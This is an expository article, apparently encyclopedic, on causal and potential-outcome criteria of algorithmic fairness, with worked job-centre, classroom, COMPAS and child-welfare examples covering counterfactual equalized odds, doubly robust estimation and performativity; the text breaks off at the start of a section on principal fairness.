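# Counterfactual and potential-outcome criteria of algorithmic fairness, and what they show about social inequality

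## Predictions, decisions and outcomes

Algorithmic fairness is the study of whether decisions based on statistical predictions treat people and social groups fairly. Its main tools are fairness criteria, which are conditions, usually written as equations, that a prediction or a decision policy either meets or fails. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, trace the idea back to the 1960s, when psychometricians began to study whether educational tests were fair. The modern debate took off in 2016 over COMPAS, a program that estimates whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants with no later arrest, COMPAS had rated black defendants high risk about twice as often as white defendants. Most criteria in that debate use only recorded facts, while causal criteria depend on what would have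 happened under an intervention that changed the decision a person received or the group they belonged to.

Public employment services, which run job centres, have a limited number of places on training courses and other support programmes. *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026) counts allocating these places to people at risk of long-term unemployment among the services' most critical tasks. In Germany, long-term unemployment means more than a year without work. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (2025) studied German unemployment spells that began between 2010 and 2015, and about 15% of them lasted that long. Some services therefore score people's risk of long-term unemployment when they register. Half of the employment services in OECD countries now use AI, though most commonly to match jobseekers with vacancies, according to the OECD's *A new dawn for public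 employment services* (2024).

When a jobseeker, Anna, registers, the centre records her group A (here gender, with A = 1 for women and A = 0 for men) and her other features X, such as education and past jobs. A model uses these to compute a risk score S between 0 and 1, which estimates her chance of long-term unemployment. If S passes a threshold, say 0.5, the model flags her as high risk by setting the predictor Ŷ to 1. A caseworker then decides whether to help Anna by giving her a training place (D = 1) or not (D = 0). A year later, the outcome Y is 1 if she is still out of work and 0 if she is not. Y = 1 is therefore the bad outcome here, whereas papers on lending often use Y = 1 for a repaid loan.

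The same score can lead to opposite decisions under different policies. *From the Fair Distribution of Predictions to the Fair Distribution of Social Goods* (Zezulka and Genin, 2024) compares two real proposals. In Flanders, the employment service uses the score to help staff decide whom to contact first, starting with those at highest risk. The Austrian service planned to sort people into those with good prospects over the next six months, those with poor prospects over the next two years, and everyone else, and to concentrate support on the last group. If the model overestimates Anna's risk, she moves up the queue in Flanders but may lose the training place in Austria. Zezulka and Genin conclude that it often makes no sense to call a predictor fair without naming the policy that uses it. *On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers* (2023) extends the point to fully automatic systems, where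 the rule that turns the estimate into an action is still a separate choice.

The distinction between score and decision has also mattered legally. Austria's data protection authority ruled against the Austrian system in August 2020. The International's *AMS Wins Legal Battle Over Scrapped Job-Matching Tool* describes the dispute as being about whether the score would significantly influence what advisers did. On 1 September 2025 the Federal Administrative Court found no breach of data protection law, and Eurofound's *Austrian court BVwG rules public employment service AMS algorithm complies with GDPR* (2025) records the court's finding that advisers kept full authority over the decision. The ruling came too late for the project, because the employment service had already had to delete the data.

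### Criteria that use recorded outcomes

The best-known criteria compare groups by counting. The figures below are invented, for a centre that registers 1,000 women and 1,000 men.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term unemployed a year later (Y = 1) | 600 | 500 |
| Flagged as high risk (Ŷ = 1) | 480 | 400 |
| Flagged, and long-term unemployed | 360 | 300 |
| Flagged, but back in work | 120 | 100 |

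*Demographic parity* (also called statistical parity) holds when the model flags the same share of each group:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1).

The vertical bar means "among people with". Here the shares are 48% and 40%, so the criterion fails. The same condition for D compares the shares of women and men who get a training place. Mitchell and colleagues give several reasons to want the criterion, including that the outcome may be unrecorded or badly measured, and that the link between group and outcome may itself be the injustice. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) object in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* that a centre could pick the right women but pick men carelessly and still meet the criterion, as long as the percentages matched. They add that even a perfect predictor fails it where the two groups differ in their outcomes.

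Their alternative is *equalized odds*, which compares people who had the same outcome:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y), for y = 0 and y = 1.

For y = 1 these are the true positive rates, the share of people who stayed out of work whom the model had flagged. In the table this is 60% for both women and men. For y = 0 they are the false positive rates, the share of people who found work whom the model had flagged. These are 30% for women (120 of 400) and 20% for men (100 of 500), so equalized odds fails. The weaker criterion of *equal opportunity* holds because it requires only equal true positive rates. A perfect predictor always satisfies equalized odds, since it flags everyone with Y = 1 and nobody with Y = 0.

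*Predictive parity* starts from the flag and looks forward to the outcome:

P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = 0) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = 1).

Of the flagged women, 75% became long-term unemployed, as did 75% of the flagged men. A caseworker can therefore interpret a flag the same way for women and men. This appeals to caseworkers because they have to act on the prediction before they know the outcome.

The mixed result in the table follows from arithmetic. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derives an identity that holds inside each group:

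FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

FPR is the false positive rate, FNR is the false negative rate (the unflagged share of those with Y = 1), PPV is the quantity that predictive parity equalizes, and p is the group's base rate (the share with Y = 1). For the women, p is 0.6, so the FPR is 1.5 × ⅓ × 0.6 = 0.3. For the men, p is 0.5, so the FPR is 1 × ⅓ × 0.6 = 0.2. If PPV is equal across groups but base rates differ, then with imperfect prediction the two error rates cannot both be equal. Base rates differed in the Florida COMPAS data that Chouldechova used, on people scored in 2013 and 2014, where 51% of black and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years. ProPublica correctly reported that the error rates were unequal, and the maker of COMPAS correctly replied that the scores satisfied predictive parity.

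Real job-centre data show a similar pattern. Zezulka and Genin fitted a model to predict long-term unemployment using Swiss records of people registered as unemployed in 2003. With a threshold of 0.5, its accuracy was about 64–65%. It flagged women 11.6 percentage points more often than men, and its true and false positive rates were 17.4 and 6.2 points higher for women. Yet the scores were roughly calibrated, meaning that women and men with the same score became long-term unemployed at about the same rate.

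Group rates leave open how any one person fares, and this gap is the starting point of *individual fairness*. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, require that similar people receive similar treatment. Their condition needs a distance d(i, j), which states how different two people are for the task at hand. Applied to risk scores, it reads

|Sᵢ − Sⱼ| ≤ d(i, j).

If Anna and Ben are 0.1 apart, their scores may differ by at most 0.1. This condition alone does not settle whom to help, because giving everyone the same score satisfies it. Dwork and colleagues choose among the permitted classifiers by minimizing the user's loss. They count obtaining the measure d among the most challenging parts of their approach. Suppose Anna spent three years out of work caring for a child and Ben, with the same qualifications, did not. Whoever sets d has to decide whether that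 makes them different for the purposes of a training place, and no calculation can settle it. Dwork and colleagues suggest that a regulator might impose the measure or a civil rights organisation might propose it, in public and open to revision.

### Potential outcomes and the missing half

Equalized odds and predictive parity treat the recorded outcome as the truth when checking a model. In a job centre, the decision helps to produce that outcome. Say Anna has a score of 0.8, gets a training place and finds work after four months. She is recorded as Ŷ = 1 and Y = 0, a false positive. But the model may have correctly predicted what would have happened without the training, and the training may have changed the outcome.

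Statisticians handle this with *potential outcomes*, a notation that Jerzy Neyman introduced for randomized experiments in 1923 and Donald Rubin later extended to other data. Each person has two of them. Y⁰ is the outcome she would have under D = 0, without the training place, and Y¹ the outcome she would have under D = 1, with it. The recorded outcome is whichever one matches the decision:

Y = D·Y¹ + (1 − D)·Y⁰.

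For Anna, D is 1, so the second term drops out and Y = Y¹ = 0. Her Y⁰ is 1 if she would have stayed out of work without the course and 0 if she would have found a job anyway, but no record can show which. For someone who did not get a place, the unobserved outcome is Y¹. In 1986 the statistician Paul Holland called this the fundamental problem of causal inference. Even unlimited data would not solve it, because nobody can both take and not take the same course at the same time.

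The notation also separates risk from benefit. Risk assessment usually treats one decision as the baseline, most often not intervening, and the relevant risk is then the chance that Y⁰ = 1. The benefit of a course is the difference between Y⁰ and Y¹. Someone at high risk may gain a great deal from training or nothing at all. Zezulka and Genin criticise the Austrian plan because its advocates inferred from poor predicted prospects that programmes would do little good, without arguing that poor prospects are evidence of small benefits.

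We do not observe Anna's own Y⁰, but under three assumptions we can learn from data how often Y⁰ equals 1 among people like her. Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2020) state these assumptions in *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* for the baseline outcome in the screening of calls to child welfare hotlines, and the same assumptions apply to the job centre.

*Consistency* is the assumption that the equation above holds in practice, so the recorded outcome for a person who got decision d is her Yᵈ. This excludes cases in which one person's outcome depends on what others received. The assumption may fail for job training. If trained jobseekers take vacancies that untrained ones would have filled, Anna's prospects depend on how many others took the course, and a single Y¹ no longer describes them.

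*Unconfoundedness* means that the recorded features include every common cause of the decision and the outcome. In symbols, Yᵈ is independent of D given A and X. Suppose caseworkers give training places to people who seem motivated at interview, motivation also helps people find work, and nobody records it. People who took the course would then do better than those who didn't, even if the course were useless. Coston and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can test this assumption. It holds by design when a computer program decides from the recorded features alone. When caseworkers decide, the assumption is more plausible if the records contain more of what they knew. The Swiss records are unusually good in this respect because they include the caseworkers' assessments of their clients' prospects.

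The third assumption, *a nonzero chance of each decision*, requires that people with the same A and X had some chance of getting a place and some chance of going without. If a centre has never sent anyone over sixty on a course, it has no record of how people over sixty do after one. A study of Y⁰ alone needs only a nonzero chance of no training. To forecast the effects of a new policy, Zezulka and Genin require only that any decision it would make for anyone had a nonzero chance in the past for people with the same A and X, a condition they call "no unprecedented decisions".

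Together the assumptions turn a question about an unseen outcome into one about recorded data:

P(Y⁰ = 1 | A, X) = P(Y⁰ = 1 | A, X, D = 0) = P(Y = 1 | A, X, D = 0).

The first step uses unconfoundedness, which means that among people with the same features, Y⁰ has the same distribution for those who received training and those who did not. The second uses consistency, which means that the recorded outcome for people with D = 0 is Y⁰. The nonzero chance of going without training guarantees that such people exist. In practice, one estimates Anna's baseline risk from untrained people who share her recorded features.

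### Two interventions, one name

*Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues, 2022) sorts causal criteria of fairness into two families by what the imagined intervention changes. In the first family, it changes the decision. For example, would Anna have stayed out of work for a year if she had not received the training place? In the second, it changes the person's group. For example, would Anna have received the same score if she had been a man?

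The two questions need different evidence. Job centres give training to some people and not to others, so records exist of people with and without it, and these are enough to answer the question about the decision if the three assumptions above hold. Job centres do not assign gender, so the question about the group requires a model of how gender shaped Anna's schooling, occupation and breaks from work. Some researchers doubt that this question is well defined. Coston and colleagues point out that the variables also play different roles. When the group changes, the group is the treatment and the decision is the outcome, whereas when the decision changes, the decision is the treatment and the outcome is what happens to the person later.

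Both families go by the name "counterfactual fairness". Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, defined the term using a change of group. Coston and colleagues also use it for their goal, though they explicitly do not change the group, and Mishler and Dalmasso (2022), in *Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed*, use "counterfactual fairness criteria" for criteria built on Y⁰. Usage is still unsettled in recent work. *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (2026) keeps to Kusner's sense, while *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) mentions criteria that change the decision as further definitions inspired by the same counterfactual idea.

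From here on, *counterfactual fairness* means only that a person's prediction or decision would have been the same had she belonged to another group. Criteria based on a change in the decision keep their own names. *Counterfactual equalized odds* replaces the recorded outcome in equalized odds with a potential outcome and, despite its name, involves no change of group. *Principal Fairness for Human and Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Imai and Jiang, 2020) defines *principal fairness* using Y⁰ and Y¹ together.

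## Criteria based on the outcome under a baseline decision

As Anna's case showed, successful training can turn a correct prediction into a recorded false positive. If a job centre's training prevents the predicted outcome for more men than women, more of these apparent mistakes will be recorded for men. An auditor who compares error rates on recorded outcomes will then find a bias against men that the model does not have.

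Coston and colleagues illustrate the effect with two classrooms. In both, teachers want to tutor the students who would fail an exam without help, and a model identifies these students perfectly. In one classroom, the tutoring clashes with the girls' sports practice, so only boys attend, and all who attend pass. Suppose this class has 100 boys and 100 girls, 40 of each would fail without a tutor, and 20 of the 40 flagged boys get one.

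| | Boys | Girls |
|---|---|---|
| Would fail without a tutor (Y⁰ = 1), all flagged | 40 | 40 |
| Flagged, tutored and passed | 20 | 0 |
| Passed the exam (Y = 0) | 80 | 60 |
| False positive rate on recorded results | 25% | 0% |
| False positive rate on Y⁰ | 0% | 0% |

The model flagged 20 boys who passed, a quarter of all the boys who did, and none of the girls who passed. All 20 boys would have failed without their tutor, so the flags were correct predictions of their results without one, although they count as errors when compared with the recorded results.

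Unequal access to tutoring gives the boys a higher false positive rate in this example, but equal access would not prevent the disparity. In a second classroom, tutoring takes place at lunch and teachers assign it at random, but the tutor is good at preparing only boys. Tutored boys pass, while tutored girls get the same results they would have got without tutoring. The boys again have the higher false positive rate.

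### Replacing Y with Y⁰

Coston and colleagues respond by restating the familiar group criteria with the baseline outcome Y⁰ in place of the recorded outcome Y. *Counterfactual base-rate parity* holds when the groups would have the same rate of bad outcomes if nobody received the intervention:

P(Y⁰ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Y⁰ = 1 | A = 1).

Base rates describe the population, not the model. Some fairness methods reweight the training data until the groups have equal base rates, and the choice between the observed outcome Y and the outcome under the baseline decision, Y⁰, determines which base rates they equalize.

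*Counterfactual predictive parity* holds when a prediction means the same baseline risk in each group:

P(Y⁰ = 1 | Ŷ = ŷ, A = 0) = P(Y⁰ = 1 | Ŷ = ŷ, A = 1), for ŷ = 0 and ŷ = 1.

*Counterfactual equalized odds* compares people who would have had the same outcome without the intervention:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y⁰ = y, A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y⁰ = y, A = 1), for y = 0 and y = 1.

At the job centre, the model must flag the same share of women as men among those who would have stayed out of work without training, and the same share among those who would have found a job anyway. The perfect model in the classrooms passes this test.

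Mishler, Kennedy and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness in Risk Assessment Instruments*, point out that demographic parity, predictive parity and equalized odds are incompatible in nearly all realistic cases, whether one uses Y⁰ or the observed outcome. They choose counterfactual equalized odds because of what it implies for decisions. If the predictor satisfies it, women and men with the same Y⁰ will get training at the same rate, provided that caseworkers decide only from the prediction and from other information that, among people with the same Y⁰, is unrelated to both the prediction and the group. Under the same condition, neither demographic parity nor predictive parity guarantees equal rates. This condition is strong, since what a caseworker learns at interview may well differ by gender, but Mishler and colleagues note that the disparity can stay small if decisions depend mainly on the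 prediction.

### When parity on recorded outcomes carries over

An auditor who has only recorded outcomes might hope that parity in Y brings parity in Y⁰ with it. For base rates, the link between the two follows from consistency:

P(Y = 1 | A) = P(Y⁰ = 1 | A) − P(D = 1, Y⁰ = 1 | A) + P(D = 1, Y¹ = 1 | A).

The second term on the right subtracts the people who got help and would have failed without it. The third adds back the people who got help and failed despite it. If the left side is equal across groups, the Y⁰ rates are equal only if the last two terms have the same sum in each group, which means that help lowered the rate of bad outcomes by the same number of percentage points for women as for men.

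This is in effect the *balance condition* that Coston and colleagues give for base rates. They prove that, given parity on recorded outcomes, counterfactual parity holds if and only if the balance condition holds. For predictive parity, the same balance must hold among people with the same prediction. For equalized odds, the condition is harder to interpret because the people recorded with Y = 1 are a mixture of unassisted people with Y⁰ = 1 and assisted people with Y¹ = 1, and the proportions can differ between groups.

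Coston and colleagues also give simpler conditions that are sufficient for balance. For base rates, the decision must be unrelated to group among people with the same Y⁰, and the decision and Y¹ must together be unrelated to group. Research on child welfare and criminal justice suggests that authorities intervene more often with some racial groups even at the same true risk, which violates the first condition. The lunchtime classroom violates the second without any bias in who gets help, because Y¹ differs between boys and girls. Equalized odds has more conditions, including equal base rates in both Y and Y⁰ and demographic parity, which means that the prediction is unrelated to group. People usually turn to equalized odds because base rates differ, so these conditions usually fail. Balance could still hold if the terms happened to cancel, but Coston and colleagues see no reason to expect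 that in any real setting.

These theorems do not assume unconfoundedness. They apply even where nobody has the data to estimate Y⁰.

A simulation by Mishler and colleagues illustrates how a model can satisfy parity in Y and still harm a disadvantaged group. A school district assigns tutors, and 40% of minority students and 20% of majority students would fail without one. Before the district adopts a model, tutors reach 60% of the minority students who need them and 40% of the majority students who do. The model satisfies equalized odds on recorded results, since in both groups it flags 80% of students who fail and 10% of students who pass. But students who pass because they had a tutor are recorded as passing, so the model flags only 10% of them. If tutoring always works and the district then tutors exactly the students the model flags, their figures imply that coverage of minority students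 in need falls from 60% to 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 38%, while coverage of majority students in need rises from 40% to 52%. Under the same policy, minority coverage falls whenever tutoring prevents failure for more than about half of the students in need who receive it.

### Estimating error rates that nobody can observe

Under the three assumptions set out earlier, the outcomes of untrained people reveal the baseline risk of everyone who shares their features, so one can fit a *counterfactual model* using only people with D = 0. Standard practice is to fit an *observational model* to everyone's recorded outcomes. If the centre has usually trained people like Anna, and training works, they tend to find jobs, so the observational model gives her a low risk score. A centre that relied on this score would stop training the people whom training helps.

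Testing a model is harder than training it because the test needs Y⁰ for everyone. Comparing its scores with Y penalizes a good counterfactual model for every successful intervention. Testing only on people with D = 0 avoids that error but introduces another, because caseworkers did not choose those people at random. For example, calls to child welfare hotlines about someone with a history of abuse are more likely to lead to an investigation, and they also come with longer records, which make it easier for a model to judge risk.

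The solution of Coston and colleagues is *doubly robust* estimation, a technique from causal inference. It needs two preliminary estimates. One is m(X), the counterfactual model's estimate of baseline risk for people with features X, which here include the group. The other is e(X), the chance that someone with features X receives the intervention, which statisticians call the propensity score. Each person i then gets a stand-in for the missing Y⁰:

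φᵢ = m(Xᵢ) + (1 − Dᵢ)/(1 − e(Xᵢ)) × (Yᵢ − m(Xᵢ)).

The first term, m(Xᵢ), is the model's best guess of Y⁰ for each person. The factor 1 − Dᵢ is 0 for people who got training, so for Anna φ is just the guess. For an untrained person the factor is 1, and the last bracket is the error of the guess, which we can compute because his recorded outcome is his Y⁰. Dividing by 1 − e(Xᵢ) gives that error extra weight, to cover similar people who did get training. Suppose Ben had no training, three-quarters of people with his features did, and his estimated risk is 0.6. His error is then multiplied by four. If he stays out of work, φ = 0.6 + 4 × 0.4 = 2.2, and if he finds a job, φ = 0.6 − 4 × 0.6 = −1.8. Neither value makes sense as one man's outcome, because only averages of φ are meaningful. For people like Ben, the average is 0.6 if that is their true risk.

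The error rates follow by using φ where one would have used Y:

counterfactual true positive rate = Σ Ŷᵢφᵢ / Σ φᵢ,

counterfactual false positive rate = Σ Ŷᵢ(1 − φᵢ) / Σ (1 − φᵢ).

The technique gets its name from how its errors combine. For people with given features, the average of φ misses the true baseline risk by

(error in m) × (error in e) / (1 − e).

If the estimate of either m or e is exactly right, the product of their errors is zero. If both are off by 0.1 and e is 0.5, the result is off by 0.02, whereas using m alone would give an error of 0.1. The product also shrinks faster than either error as data accumulate, so an analyst can estimate m and e with flexible machine-learning methods and still get reliable confidence intervals. Mishler and colleagues recommend fitting m and e on one part of the sample and averaging φ on another.

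Because φ can be far outside the range from 0 to 1, an estimated error rate can be too. Wastvedt, Huling and Wolfson (2022) avoid this in *An intersectional framework for counterfactual fairness in risk prediction* by dropping m and reweighting the people with D = 0. Their main estimates stay between 0 and 1 but depend entirely on getting e right.

### What the experiments found

Coston and colleagues first tested the method on 100,000 synthetic cases, for which they knew both potential outcomes. Without treatment, 40% of cases in each of two groups would have had the bad outcome. Treatment cut a person's risk to a tenth of its baseline level in both groups, but 71% of one group received it and only 40% of the other. The observational model appeared better than the counterfactual one when evaluated on recorded outcomes, but worse when evaluated on the true values of Y⁰. The doubly robust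 evaluation came closest to the results from the true values.

They then applied a standard post-processing method, which adjusts a finished model's scores to equalize the groups' error rates on recorded outcomes. The rates in the table are *generalized* rates, which average the scores instead of counting flags. For example, the generalized false negative rate is the average of 1 − S among people with the bad outcome.

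| False negative rate | More often treated group | Less often treated group |
|---|---|---|
| On Y, before adjustment | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| On Y, after adjustment | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| On Y⁰, before adjustment | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| On Y⁰, after adjustment | 0.58 | 0.64 |

The adjustment removed a gap of 0.02 on recorded outcomes but created one of 0.06 on baseline outcomes. It also made the scores worse for both groups, especially the group that had received less treatment. The size of these effects depends on how well treatment works. In variants where treatment cut risk to 30% of its baseline level instead of 10%, the adjustment left a gap of only 0.01.

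The real data came from the child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, with over 30,000 calls and more than 1,000 recorded features for each. The baseline decision was to "screen out" a call, meaning that nobody investigates, and the outcome was another call about the family within six months. No one knows Y⁰ for the investigated families, so Coston and colleagues looked for an independent check on the two models. Social workers later placed some of the investigated children outside the home, presumably those at greatest risk. The county investigated about half of all calls. If it had let the observational model choose the same share, the investigations would have included only about half of the calls that led to placement, no more than a random choice would have included. With the counterfactual model, they would have included 73%. The observational model even classed more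 cases as high-risk among the screened-out calls than among the calls that led to placement.

The check assumes that social workers judge risk well, and it covers only families who were investigated, where the observational model has its known weakness. It also tests accuracy rather than fairness. In the county data, whether the counterfactual model looks fair depends on how it is evaluated. Compared with recorded outcomes, the same score seemed to correspond to different levels of risk for black and white families, because black families were more likely to be investigated and investigation reduced their risk. Under the doubly robust evaluation, the scores were well calibrated for both groups. Coston and colleagues did not run the post-processing experiment on these data, where error rates were already balanced by race, so the finding that a fairness correction can widen a gap comes only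 from the synthetic data.

### Building predictors that satisfy the criterion

Coston and colleagues explained how to measure counterfactual equalized odds but not how to achieve it. Mishler and colleagues supplied the first method, which adapts the post-processing technique that Hardt and colleagues designed for recorded outcomes. It takes an existing yes/no predictor and changes some of its answers at random, using four probabilities, one for each combination of group and original answer. The method chooses these probabilities to minimize a weighted sum of false positives and false negatives, measured on Y⁰. It also keeps the gaps between the groups' error rates below limits set by the user. Because the weighted sum and the gaps are linear in the four probabilities, this is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly. The adjusted predictor needs only the original answer and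 the person's group, so an agency can add the adjustment to a commercial product whose workings are secret.

They tried it on the COMPAS data from Broward County, Florida, covering 5,278 black and white defendants between 2013 and 2016. The baseline decision was release, and Y⁰ was whether a defendant would reoffend within two years if released. With each gap limited to 0.05, the estimated error rates on Y⁰ changed as follows.

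| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate, black defendants | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| False positive rate, white defendants | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| False negative rate, black defendants | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| False negative rate, white defendants | 0.53 | 0.41 |

The method changed 9% of the labels and raised the overall error rate from 0.36 to 0.39. It moved 9% of high-risk black defendants to low risk and 23% of low-risk white defendants to high risk. The gap in false positives closed mainly because more white defendants who would not have reoffended were labeled high risk. The false positive rate for black defendants fell by four percentage points. Mishler and colleagues present the exercise as an illustration, not a finding about COMPAS, because they had few features with which to justify unconfoundedness.

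Changing answers at random is also a crude method. On the Allegheny data, when Mishler and colleagues weighted false negatives more than twice as heavily as false positives, the best adjusted predictor flagged every call. When they weighted false positives more than one and a half times as heavily as false negatives, it flagged almost none. Both predictors satisfy counterfactual equalized odds, because treating everyone alike leaves no gaps in error rates between groups, but neither helps decide which calls to investigate.

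Later methods therefore apply the criterion at an earlier stage. *FADE* (Mishler and Kennedy, 2021) combines old and new predictors in a weighted sum and chooses the weights to balance accuracy against fairness on either Y or Y⁰. On the COMPAS data, it improved both accuracy and fairness over the original scores. *Doubly Robust Counterfactual Classification* (Kim, Kennedy and Zubizarreta, 2023) trains a classifier for potential outcomes directly, lets the user add constraints, and applies the method to recidivism.

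Wastvedt and colleagues extend the criterion to more than two groups by comparing every pair of groups formed by crossing characteristics such as race and sex. In their simulation, a measure that took each characteristic separately largely missed a growing false negative rate in the smallest combined group, while an average over all pairs detected it. Small groups also provide little data, so a later paper, *Counterfactual fairness for small subgroups* (Wastvedt, Huling and Wolfson, 2023), borrows information from outside datasets that record features and group membership but not outcomes. The researchers applied both methods to a COVID-19 risk model used by a large health system in the American Midwest. *FairLogue* (2026) turns the pairwise comparison into a software toolkit for clinical models. It describes the comparison as reassigning people to other groups, but the error rates it starts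 from are based on changing the treatment, so the two meanings of "counterfactual" are still easy to confuse.

### What happens once the predictor is in use

A predictor that informs decisions changes the outcomes it predicts, an effect that researchers call *performativity*. Mishler and Dalmasso ask what this does to fairness criteria. They assume that the population stays the same, including everyone's features and potential outcomes, and that only the decision process changes. For people with given characteristics, the recorded rate of Y = 1 at time t is

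(1 − πₜ) × P(Y⁰ = 1) + πₜ × P(Y¹ = 1),

where πₜ is the share who receive the intervention. Deploying the predictor changes πₜ, so the recorded rate changes too, and with it any error rate or predictive value that uses Y.

Their first example concerns loans, with Y = 1 for an applicant who later becomes a homeowner. Lenders approve 30% of low-income applicants, whatever their sex. Without a loan, 30% of low-income applicants become homeowners, and with one, 81% do. A model that looks only at income predicts that low-income applicants will not become homeowners. Before deployment, this prediction is correct for 55% of low-income women and 55% of low-income men, so predictive parity holds for negative predictions. Suppose lenders then use the model to help the sex with lower average income, and approve 90% of its low-income applicants. The prediction is now correct for only 24% of that group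 and still for 55% of the other. The model now violates predictive parity, measured on recorded outcomes, because lenders used it to help the disadvantaged group.

Deployment does not change whether the criterion based on Y⁰ is met. Without a loan, 70% of low-income applicants of either sex would not become homeowners, both before and after deployment. Demographic parity does not change either, since it involves only predictions and the population is the same.

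Mishler and Dalmasso prove that fairness on recorded outcomes *can* be lost in this way. Error rates and predictive values may change, and if they change by different amounts in the two groups, a predictor that was fair stops being fair. The amounts need not differ. If the lenders in the example had approved 90% of low-income applicants of both sexes, the prediction would have been right for 24% of each, and predictive parity would have held. Some later papers present this possibility as certain or nearly certain. Zezulka and Genin write in *Performativity and Prospective Fairness* (2023) that meeting such criteria at training "virtually ensures" their violation after deployment, and in their 2024 paper that it "necessitates" the violation. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) correctly reports the result as a possibility.

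The favourable results about Y⁰ also depend on the assumption that the population does not change. *Addressing Polarization and Unfairness in Performative Prediction* (2024) describes a case in which people respond to a model by improving their recorded features, one group by twice as much as the other, while their true outcomes stay the same. A threshold that was fair at the start then becomes unfair. Because the predictions have shifted, neither demographic parity nor a criterion on Y⁰ would be guaranteed to hold. At a job centre, Y⁰ could also change if trained jobseekers take vacancies from untrained ones.

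Deployment can make Y⁰ criteria impossible to check even when they remain satisfied. If the centre starts to train everyone whom the model flags, then within a year it has no recent records of flagged people who went untrained, which it would need to estimate baseline risk. Lenders face a similar problem, known as *selective labels*, because they learn whether an applicant repays only if they grant the loan. Juan Perdomo and colleagues showed in 2020 that repeated retraining on fresh data settles on a stable model under certain conditions. But Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, prove that a lender who retrains only on accepted applicants can end up as far from that model as the range of possible models allows, even if the population never reacts to the lender's decisions. In their example, the lender rejects a type of applicant that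 makes up 90% of the pool. All of these applicants would repay, but the lender never finds out, and each round of retraining confirms the rule that excludes them. The paper proposes assuming a range for each rejected applicant's chance of repaying and training the model against the worst case in that range. A centre could also keep a little randomness in who gets a place, so that each person has the nonzero chance of either decision that estimation requires.

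### Hidden confounding

Doubly robust estimation protects against poor models of m and e, but not against caseworkers having acted on something that nobody recorded. If they favoured motivated people, as in the earlier example, the outcomes of the untrained overstate the baseline risk of the trained. This error can differ by group, for instance if caseworkers weighed motivation more heavily for men. A test of counterfactual equalized odds would then show a false gap or miss a real one.

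*Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy, 2022) replaces the single estimate with a range. Suppose half of a group got training, and 40% of the untrained half became long-term unemployed. Under unconfoundedness, we could assume that the trained half would have had the same rate without training. If we instead allow their rate to differ by up to ten percentage points, the baseline rate for the whole group lies between 35% and 45%. Rambachan and colleagues also derive such ranges for true and false positive rates, and show how to justify their width, for example from the random assignment of cases to judges.

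They applied the approach to personal loan applications at a large Australian bank. In an analysis that ignored hidden confounding, the bank's credit score appeared more accurate for applicants with higher incomes. They then calculated the "breakdown" level, the amount of hidden confounding at which this difference between income groups would disappear. People who know how the bank's lending works would have to judge whether that amount is plausible.

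Data from before a treatment existed can sometimes get around this problem, because nobody could receive the treatment and everyone's recorded outcome is Y⁰. Byun, Sam and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Fairness under Unobserved Confounding*, use such data to estimate risk, and then set bounds on how often high-risk people in each group received the treatment once it was available. They studied the COVID-19 drug Paxlovid and found racial inequity in its allocation that hidden factors could explain only if they were stronger than the important recorded ones. A job centre could do the same with records from the years before it introduced a new course. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) extends the approach to the trade-off between accuracy and fairness, and works out what one can conclude about the best attainable combinations of the two when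 some outcomes are missing.

### Which baseline?

These criteria require a baseline decision, which is easiest to choose where the law or the job settles it. Hotline workers must act whenever a child seems to be in danger, however likely an investigation is to succeed, so they need to know the risk without an investigation. In lending, the relevant risk is default on a granted loan, so the baseline is the favourable decision. It can also be hard to tell from the data who received the baseline decision. The COMPAS records do not state who was released before trial, so Mishler and colleagues counted everyone who left jail within three days as released, a cut-off they call somewhat arbitrary.

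Job centres have no obvious "no intervention" option. The Swiss records that Zezulka and Genin use cover six labour market programmes, and in many OECD countries people outside such programmes must still look for work. Y⁰ is then the outcome under whatever ordinary service the centre offered when the data were collected. If that service improves, the old estimates of baseline risk are out of date, even if the training courses and the jobseekers stay the same.

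The choice of baseline can also change whether a model satisfies a fairness criterion. In the lunchtime classroom, where the tutor could help only boys, suppose again that 40 of 100 boys and 40 of 100 girls would fail without help. With "no tutor" as the baseline, the perfect model, which flags exactly these 80 students, satisfies counterfactual equalized odds. With "tutored" as the baseline, all 100 boys would pass, including the 40 the model flagged, so their false positive rate is 40%. The girls' results are the same with or without the tutor, so their rate is 0%, and the same model now fails the criterion. Both baselines are reasonable, since the first identifies the students who need help and the second shows that this tutor would not help the girls among them.

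Coston and colleagues limit their measures to settings where decision-makers want to help the people at highest risk, and suggest other measures where the aim is to help those who would respond best. A teacher choosing ten students for this tutor needs to know both who is at risk and who would respond. Criteria based on Y⁰ alone cannot identify who would respond, so principal fairness uses Y⁰ and Y¹ together.

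## Criteria based on the outcomes under every decision

In the lunchtime classroom, 40 boys and 40 girls would fail without a tutor, and the tutor can help only the boys. Suppose the school has 20 places. If it gives ten to each sex, it satisfies counterfactual equalized odds and saves ten students from failing. If it gives all 20 to boys, it saves 20 but violates the criterion, because boys and girls with the same Y⁰ get places at different rates.

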